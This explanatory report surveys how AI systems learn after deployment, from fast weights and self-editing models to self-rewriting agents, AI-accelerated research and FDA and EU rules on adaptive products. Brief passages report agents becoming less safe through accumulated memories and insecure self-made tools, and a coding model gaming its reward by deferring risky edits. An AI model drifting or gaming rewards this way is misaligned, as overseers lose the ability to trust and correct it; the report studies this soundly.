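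In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with two simple classifiers on six text-sorting tasks, using the same examples for all of them. The classifiers were logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent, and nearest neighbour, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. On average the language models behaved more like nearest neighbour, but sometimes they behaved like neither. For example, on a sentiment task with 20 examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 92% and both classifiers scored 73%. Narnoli and Surdeanu suspect that language models fall back on knowledge in their weights when the examples aren't very relevant. Logistic regression is about the simplest learner that uses gradient descent, so a more complex one might have matched the language models more closely.

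*When Context Sticks* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models learn from examples in a prompt mainly by using a few parts of their attention layers, which carry a compact representation of the task called a function vector. On that account, the examples mostly serve to select among skills the model already has.

Dherin and colleagues also write their implicit updates as gradient descent, but they concede that this is partly a matter of algebra, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their regression experiment is better evidence, because the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as updates from real fine-tuning. So small transformers trained for regression can do something close to gradient descent, but there is little evidence that chatbots do. The stored weights stay the same whether or not a model does this.

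### Fast weights and the delta rule

Some models run gradient descent as they read. The formula is part of their architecture, so nobody has to infer this from their behaviour. These models use fast weights, which are runtime state that they treat like weights and rewrite as input arrives.

The main reason is to save computation. Standard attention keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. A fast-weight layer instead compresses the earlier tokens into a matrix S of fixed size. The idea dates from the early 1990s. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that attention without softmax is mathematically equivalent to a fast-weight layer.

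For each token, the layer's ordinary weights produce a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under that label. The oldest rule adds the pair to the matrix S: S ← S + vkᵀ. To look something up, the layer multiplies S by a query vector that resembles the key. This rule works poorly when two tokens share a key, because their values are added together.

Schlag and colleagues replaced this with the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key:

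S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The number β, normally between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write. The rule is a gradient step, as a short calculation shows. Let the loss be half the squared distance between what the matrix returns and what it should return:

L = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The entry of S in row i and column j affects only the i-th component of Sk, in proportion to the j-th component of k. The derivative of L with respect to that entry is therefore (Sk − v)ᵢkⱼ. Collecting these derivatives for every row and column gives the gradient, (Sk − v)kᵀ. Gradient descent with learning rate β subtracts β times the gradient:

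S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Suppose S starts at zero and the layer stores v = (4, 2) under the key k = (1, 0), with β = 1. The matrix now returns (4, 2) for that key. If a later token has the same key and the value (5, 2), the old rule would make the matrix return (9, 4). The delta rule adds only the difference, (1, 0), so the matrix returns (5, 2). If β were 0.5 for this second update, the matrix would return (4.5, 2).

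This update has the same four parts as a training step on the one-weight model and differs only in where the overwritten number is stored. S is stored in the chip's working memory, not in the weights file, and it normally starts at zero for each new text. The ordinary weights that produce k, v and β stay fixed while the model runs. The developer trained them so that these small updates help the model predict text.

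What S learns depends on the pairs the layer feeds it. The usual delta layer pairs each token's key with the same token's value. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) instead pair each value with the previous token's key, so that S learns to predict what comes next. Their variants remained competitive at ordinary language modelling and did better at adding numbers with more digits than those in training. Zhang and colleagues describe the whole family as continual learning, with one setting for how readily S takes in new material and another for how fast it forgets.

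Some large released models already use delta-rule layers. In *Kimi K3* (July 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 69 of which use a version of the delta rule called Kimi Delta Attention. Anyone can now download the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported. In the Qwen3.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, three of every four layers use another version, Gated DeltaNet. The largest Qwen3.5 model examined in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) has 397 billion parameters and uses Gated DeltaNet in 45 of its 60 layers.

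The amount of rewriting is easy to estimate for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B*, it has 64 layers, of which 48 are Gated DeltaNet layers. Each has 48 value heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) with vectors of length 128. If each head keeps a 128-by-128 matrix, the model holds

48 × 48 × 128 × 128 ≈ 38 million

fast weights. That is about 0.14% of its 27 billion stored parameters, and the model can revise them at every token. A developer who had to get approval for each change would need a signature for every word.

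These layers are also designed to forget. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet shrinks the old contents of the matrix by a single factor before each write, whereas Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each component of the key. Kimi Delta Attention can therefore keep some kinds of information while dropping others. In *Stuck on "A"* (2026), researchers converted 21 layers of a small Qwen model to Kimi Delta Attention. With their starting settings, the typical component lost half its contents in about six tokens, though training can lengthen that time.

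However, fast weights don't always disappear when a request ends. Moonshot saves its model's state after the model reads some text and reuses that state when a later request begins with the same text. The company reports that it can do this for more than 90% of the input in coding work. The saved state contains only what the model would compute again from the same text, so nothing learned from one user carries over to another. But the same storage could preserve a state that kept changing from one conversation to the next.

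In all of these designs, fixed weights control the changing ones. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) removes that separation. A single matrix produces the output and also the key, value and learning rate for its own next update, so the weights that control learning change too.

### Test-time training

Because a single matrix can store only a limited amount, test-time training replaces it with a small neural network, whose parameters the model updates by gradient descent as it reads. Yu Sun and colleagues built such layers in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). As each token arrives, the layer makes two versions of it and trains the small network to produce one from the other, using squared error as the loss. If the small network is a single matrix and the layer updates it after every token, the method is essentially the delta rule.

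The layers start each new text with the same initial values, which the developer sets during ordinary training. Sun and colleagues found that, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, their layers' predictions kept improving as the context grew to 32,000 tokens. Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size state, stopped improving after 16,000.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google described in *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* (2024), uses a similar inner network as a long-term memory beside ordinary attention. It also learns to return the right value for each key. The size of the gradient serves as a measure of surprise: if the memory already returns nearly the right value, the gradient is small and little changes. Writing M for the memory's parameters and u for the size and direction of the update, each step is

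u ← ηu − θ × gradient

M ← (1 − α)M + u

The first line adds momentum to the memory's updates. With η = 0.9, a surprising token keeps contributing to later updates, at 90% strength for the next token and 81% for the one after. This helps because important details often follow the surprise. The α in the second line makes old contents fade. The model computes η, θ and α from the input, so it can learn when to forget.

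The Google researchers tested Titans in versions with under a billion parameters. It outperformed transformers and recent fixed-state designs on language modelling, and it could find facts hidden in texts of more than two million tokens. As with Sun's layers, the memory resets for each new text, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

Behrouz and another group of colleagues later argued in *Nested Learning* (2025) that the line between a model's architecture and its training is partly artificial. They described a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own loss and update rate. In a standard model, attention adapts at every token, while the weights change only during training. They proposed adding components that update at rates between these two.

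Their demonstration model, Hope, does this in two ways. It has a memory, based on the one in Titans, that also learns how to update itself, much like the self-referential matrix. It also has a chain of small networks that update at different intervals, some every few tokens and others far more rarely. At up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text somewhat better than Titans and standard transformers and scored higher on common-sense questions. These small-scale results on standard tests are weak evidence of how it would learn over months of use. But a component that updates very rarely would hardly change during one conversation, so it's useful mainly if its values last longer than that. Hope therefore has a less natural point for a reset than the other designs that learn while reading.

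*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a method that trains a model directly on predicting text. The earlier layers train their inner networks on an artificial task, matching keys to values, in the hope that this will help with prediction. With the end-to-end method, the model tries to predict each next token as it reads a long document, measures its error with the same loss that its developers used in the original training, and updates part of its own weights. The developers prepare for this with meta-learning, a kind of training meant to find starting weights from which a few such updates will help as much as possible.

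To limit the damage from these updates, the researchers changed only the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the model's blocks, and they gave those blocks a second, fixed network to protect older knowledge. Attention covered only the last 8,000 tokens, so the model could use earlier text only through the updated weights. The model started each new document from the meta-learned values.

With 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster on the same chip. Other fast methods fell further behind full attention as the context grew, but this one didn't. But it was much worse than full attention at finding one specific detail in a long text. Compressing a document into weights preserves its general meaning better than details such as exact numbers.

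This is the closest that temporary learning comes to ordinary training. It changes the model's own feedforward weights, which have approved values in the file, rather than an extra matrix that starts at zero. It also uses the same loss that the model was trained with. The changes are temporary only because the program reloads the original values, and a programmer could leave out that step.

### Models that write their own training data

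SEAL, the system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), is designed to make lasting updates to a model's weights. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Software then fine-tunes the model using the self-edit. A second training process teaches the model to write better self-edits by testing several and training the model on those that improved its performance.

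One test used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which a solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, write 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles. They applied each self-edit separately and rewarded it only if the model then solved the puzzle. They then had the trained model write five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% for self-edits from the untrained model and 0% with no weight update.

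The experiment was smaller than the percentages suggest. It used eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the scores correspond to 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The researchers also chose puzzles they knew the model could solve with well-designed fine-tuning, and SEAL still did worse than that fine-tuning. The result shows that a model can learn to choose useful updates for itself, but not how well this would work on harder problems.

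SEAL's other test is closer to what a company might want. The model read a passage, wrote out its implications and trained on them, then answered questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers. After two rounds of learning to write self-edits, the model reached 47.0%, slightly better than when it trained on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The method resembles what Lampinen and colleagues did by hand, which was to turn inferences made in context into training data.

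SEAL is hard to use continuously for two reasons. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined over successive self-edits, a kind of forgetting also seen in other fine-tuning. It was also slow, because judging each self-edit meant fine-tuning and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even at this small scale.

SEAL's model also had less freedom than its name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that used Qwen3-8B, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model. But in both projects the model chose only training data and settings, while people chose the tasks, the test of success and the fixed procedure for updating the weights. The model that Fan and colleagues studied had more control in one respect, because it wrote its new weight values directly.

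### Adapters generated from a document

SEAL still needs a fine-tuning run for every update. Another approach trains a second network to read a document and put out finished weights for the first one. The weights take the form of an adapter, and the usual kind replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Developers normally find B and A by gradient descent. A generator produces them in a single pass, about as quickly as a model reads a prompt.

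Like a generator, Dherin's "thought patch" turns a context into a fixed addition to the weights. But the patch comes from a formula fitted to one context, while a generator learns from many documents how to convert a new document.

Tong Chen and colleagues tested the idea in *Generative Adapter* (2024) on questions about news articles, using contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. They scored answers out of 100 by how far their words overlapped with the correct answer. Generated adapters scored 31.5 and ordinary fine-tuning 19.5, a large improvement that still leaves many answers wrong. A 2026 successor, *Doc-to-LoRA*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, could store a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as the underlying model could normally read, and retrieve it almost every time. But finding one planted fact is much easier than answering varied questions about a real document.

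A generated adapter can be discarded after use or saved and reused indefinitely. In either case, the weights of the original model and the generator stay fixed. A company could therefore approve both models once and still use a new set of working weights for every document its customers upload.

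## How AI systems improve without changing their own weights

A company could ban generated adapters, self-edits and every other kind of new weight and still make its AI products much better by letting the model reason for longer, giving it better tools or having it write better instructions for itself. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call such improvements "non-model gains". Most of them work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They worry that developers and regulators concentrate on testing a model before release, while its abilities increasingly depend on what people add afterwards.

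### Computation, tools and secrets

The simplest addition is more computation while the model runs, which produces an "inference gain". A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose it has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a test can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

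1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The model's weights stay the same from the first attempt to the tenth. In practice, the gain from repeated attempts is often smaller because they aren't fully independent and many problems have no test to identify a correct answer. It can still be enough for a small model to match a bigger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining attempts that let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

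"Systems gain" is improvement that comes from the software around a model, called a scaffold. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent built on a language model to find a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for cyber espionage. Scaffolds cost little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a design once it is public.

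"Asset gain" comes from assets the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise. Its size is hard to estimate because the owners keep these assets secret, but Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have.

"Non-model" gains can include changes to the weights. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, and specialised data may have its effect through further training. A static-weight rule would let people fine-tune a model or train it further on specialised data, but a deployed model would need approval to do either to itself.

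One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold or extra computation can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that more people can do something dangerous as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. They want to keep rules about models and add other rules alongside them.

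That addresses concerns about misuse better than concerns about self-improvement, which depend on whether a model with fixed weights can keep improving or soon stops. Experiments with systems that improve their own prompts, memories and code partly answer this question.

### Prompts that evolve

GEPA, a method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improves only a system's prompts. It starts with a simple prompt and some practice tasks, and repeats a short cycle:

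1. The software picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a few tasks. It records the reasoning, the tool calls, the score and any feedback, such as an error message.
2. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new prompt.
3. The system tries the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score rises, the prompt joins the pool, and the software scores it on a separate set of tasks.

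When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best average score on the separate set.

The choice in the first step matters because always picking the best prompt can stop the search from finding further improvements. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks, prompt B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and prompt C scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. C has a higher average than B but isn't the best on any task, so GEPA doesn't pick it. A is best on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. B may contain a lesson about the third task that A lacks.

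In one test, a system had to find a second document to complete an answer. Its original prompt was one line naming the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt was a long page of advice. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the system should search for the region.

GEPA was compared with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights. On six tasks with the open model Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts per task, while GEPA used as few as roughly 700, about one thirty-fifth as many. GEPA also improved systems built on GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model whose weights customers never receive.

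Each of these prompts was specialised for one kind of task, so the comparison doesn't show that prompts can replace training in general. But a rule prohibiting weight updates might do very little to hinder a company that wants a model to do one job better.

### Lessons from experience

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps much of GRPO's procedure but drops the weight update. In ordinary GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, a reward model scores each answer, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the first and last have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. The training software rescales these advantages and uses them to calculate new weights.

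The training-free version also produces a group of answers and scores them. It then has a language model compare the good answers with the bad ones and write down what made the difference, instead of calculating a number for each answer. These lessons go into the context the next time the model faces a similar problem. The weights stay fixed, and the researchers report better results from only a few training examples, at a lower cost than conventional reinforcement learning.

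Written lessons also helped in the banking test by Tablan and colleagues, but the model learned from correct solutions, and in many jobs nobody can supply those.

*Reflective Context Learning* (2026) treats choosing a model's context as an optimisation problem, much like training its weights. Someone drafting a rule can't easily distinguish this from ordinary prompting, because the model receives text in both cases.

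### An agent that rewrites its own code

Changing the scaffold's code gives a system more freedom than changing its prompts. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a practical AI system. An extra testing tool, for instance, might help one agent and confuse another.

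*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a frozen language model, a short program and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own program. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

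After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of changes to existing software projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long contexts, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

Two control experiments help explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never made any. In the other, each agent built only on the latest version, with no archive. The full system beat both, which suggests that improvements helped produce further improvements.

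Still, the starting agent was deliberately basic, and some of the gain came from adding features that a human engineer would have added anyway. The method is also expensive, since every round produces a new agent to test. To save money, Zhang and colleagues first tested each new agent on ten tasks and ran longer tests only on the promising ones.

The system couldn't alter the language model or the process that chose parents and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues write that such agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, which they left for later work because of the computation involved. A static-weight rule would matter only at that point, and until then the agent can rewrite nearly everything else about itself. Some of the features also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so these gains can persist after the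 original model is replaced.

Later systems have removed some of the restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants because a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, without a separate improvement phase. Hyperagents, a further successor, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

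### Safety losses with fixed weights

An agent that improves itself without changing its weights can also become less safe. In their misevolution study, Shao and colleagues examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task). Self-trained models became less safe, and so did agents as they accumulated memories. Agents also introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. These problems affected agents built on leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

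The memory result fits the finding that a prompt can have the same effect as a change of weights. If harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, a context full of past successes might too. A company could pass every check on its weights file and still have an agent that behaves worse in December than in its January safety test.

Bad memories and faulty tools are easier to undo than bad weights, but harder to notice. An inspector can detect new weights by comparing the weight file with the approved one, but memory files are expected to change, since an agent may add to them after every task. A rule against changing weights therefore covers the changes that are hardest to repair, but not some that happen far more often.

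A fair comparison of the harm each route does would start with copies of the same agent, let each improve by a different route until all had gained the same amount of ability, and then run the same safety tests on them. Without such a comparison, there is little reason to assume that freezing the weights removes most of the danger.

### Training a successor

Like Good's ultraintelligent machine, a model can help build its replacement without changing its own weights. This is the largest gap in the rule. The model can write the training code, prepare data, run experiments and interpret the results. Engineers then train a new model with separate weights.

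AI companies already work this way to a considerable extent. Anthropic tests each new model by having it try to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

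Writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up progress, since researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the rate of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate wouldn't have surprised METR.

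The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

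Models that Anthropic had not released affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. A static-weight rule that defined "deployed" as "released to the public" would not cover these models, even though they may be doing the most to speed up research.

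Readers can't check most of the case for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

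### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes mattering more in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this would mean AI is helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

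A model's capability depends on the computation used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that computation. Suppose growth in computation has been contributing 1 unit of progress a year and better methods 2 units, for a total of 3. Doubling the total to 6 without faster growth in computation would require 5 units from better methods, 2.5 times as much as before. If the two had contributed equally, better methods would have to contribute three times as much. Given the other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

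Better methods require researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but Cotra's depends on a series of rough assumptions, so the agreement may be partly luck.

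Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much credit AI should get. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy more computers for their experiments, and those computers speed up progress too. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress on methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is writing about the computation used for research.

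Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still started the process. Tadepalli's point matters more for policy, because if progress needs a lot of computation for experiments, a government could slow it by limiting that computation. Tadepalli thinks the result favours such limits. Freezing the weights of the models that help with the research would not slow progress comparably.

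Anthropic's safety policy already treats this kind of acceleration as a warning sign. Its threshold is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. The company's public risk report in August described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the early warning threshold had already been crossed. None of these judgements depends on whether a model had changed its own weights.

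### Which routes the rule would close

The rule would block a model from overwriting its own weights, whether it wrote the new values directly or, like SEAL, trained on data it produced. It would also block a pipeline that released new weights without any human decision. Better prompts, stored lessons, new tools, rewritten scaffolds and extra computation would remain legal, and GEPA's results suggest that on narrow tasks they can improve performance more than a round of training. The frozen model may eventually limit these gains, but the experiments so far were too short to find such a limit.

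Successor training falls between these. If the law treats a successor as the same model as the one it replaces, a person must approve each handover. That wouldn't stop AI from doing the research, but it would delay each new generation, and the delay would matter more as research got faster. Suppose a new generation takes 100 days of research and 10 days of review. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 110 days to 20, so progress is only 5.5 times as fast and review takes up half the time.

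This works only if the company must wait for approval before using the new model in its own research. Otherwise, the company would immediately start using the model to develop the next generation, and the review would delay only customers' access. A rule without that condition would barely affect successor training, which is one reason some bills address automated AI research directly.

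## Existing laws on products that learn after approval

Regulators of medical devices, machinery and aircraft have already had to decide how to treat products that learn after approval. European aviation officials want the model to stay frozen, so that each new version counts as a change to the approved system. US medical regulators and the EU's AI Act let a company make changes without new approval if it described them in advance.

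### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, distinguished "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. When the agency later settled its policy, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

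A locked algorithm resembles a model with static weights, but the FDA defined it by its output rather than its weights. A chatbot that picks its tokens partly at random can answer the same question differently each time without any change to its weights. It would comply with a static-weight rule but fail to meet the FDA's definition, which suits a program that reads a scan and returns a score.

A locked device may need retraining as patients and treatments change. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer must return to the FDA if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For many devices this means a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence. A company that retrained its model every three months could have to file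 four submissions a year.

### Approving changes before they happen

In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan PCCP Guide* traces this power to section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each one.

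The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA published a draft in April 2023 and a first final version in December 2024. The recommendations are not binding, but the FDA's power to authorise a plan comes from the statute.

Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, describes the three parts of a plan:

- **The planned changes.** The manufacturer lists what it intends to alter, in enough detail for someone to test each change.
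- **The protocol.** This covers how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and release it.
- **The impact assessment.** Here the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA's 2019 paper gives the example of a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when they suggest that the patient is becoming unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model on hospital data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

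Suppose the plan requires each new version to catch at least 95% of emergencies and raise fewer than 20 false alarms a day on a fixed set of recordings. (These figures are invented.) The company can release a retrained model that catches 96% with 12 false alarms. Nurses might well prefer a version that catches 93% with only five false alarms, but the company can't release it under the plan.

In the FDA's example, the manufacturer discovers that its retrained model can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. Doctors would probably value this more than fewer false alarms. But the plan doesn't cover prediction, which is a new claim about what the device does, so the company needs another submission. A plan therefore limits a device's purpose as well as its performance, which a rule about weights alone would not do.

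The protocol also requires every new set of weights to pass a test. This helps with the variation between training runs that Fraser and colleagues found, but not with faults nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Updates without a person

The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates. A manufacturer's plan must state whether software will make the changes automatically or people will take part. It must also state whether all devices will receive the same change or each hospital's copy may adapt to local patients.

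US law already accepts, at least in principle, a device that changes its own weights without anybody approving the new values. People have instead approved the planned changes, the training method and the tests. A static-weight rule that required a decision on each update would make the same device illegal.

Local adaptation is harder to supervise. If 500 hospitals each had a device that retrained once a month, the manufacturer would have 6,000 new versions to test and record every year. Two copies might also treat the same patient differently. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) distinguishes this variation between sites from variation over time, and either could confuse a doctor who has learned what to expect from the device.

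Cursor's five-hour training cycle would fit awkwardly into such a plan. The company could describe its data, reward and tests in advance, then release any version that passed. But its engineers also rewrote the reward when Composer began putting off risky edits. That changed the training method, so the fix would probably have needed a new submission. The faulty version would have stayed in use during the review unless the plan allowed a return to an earlier one.

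RAPS's *Experts* reports that, according to FDA official Kathryn Drzewiecki, plans are optional for manufacturers but can reduce the number of supplemental applications. The approach is also spreading beyond AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the agency's device centre's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on change plans for medical devices generally.

### Learning under the EU AI Act

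The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers models whether or not they learn in use. Its definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An introductory passage explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Because the definition says "may", a company can't avoid the Act by freezing a model's weights.

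The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those banks use to judge a person's creditworthiness. Article 15 allows these systems to keep learning after sale, but the developer must eliminate or reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop.

Suppose a bank lends only to people whom its model gives at least an 80% chance of repaying. Based on old records, the model gives people with short credit histories a 70% chance, although the true figure is 90%. The bank rejects all of them, so it never collects new repayment records for this group, and the estimate stays at 70% however often the model retrains. The bank could correct the estimate by lending to a random 100 of these applicants, about 90 of whom would repay.

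Freezing the weights would also leave this bank's estimate wrong. Article 15 can require a remedy in such cases because it deals with the quality of what a system learns.

The provider of a high-risk system (the company responsible for it) must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change requires another assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

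Article 43 makes an exception that works much like the FDA's plans. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The bank could describe monthly retraining within set limits on error and bias, and each month's model would legally remain the same system. If the bank began using the model to set insurance prices, that change of purpose would require a new assessment.

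The EU system differs from the US one mainly in who approves the plan. FDA staff review a medical manufacturer's plan before authorising it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and needs no outside approval beforehand. The company therefore decides how much its system may learn and judges whether those limits are adequate. Authorities can investigate later, but a static-weight rule that accepted this kind of approval would rely heavily on the company's good faith.

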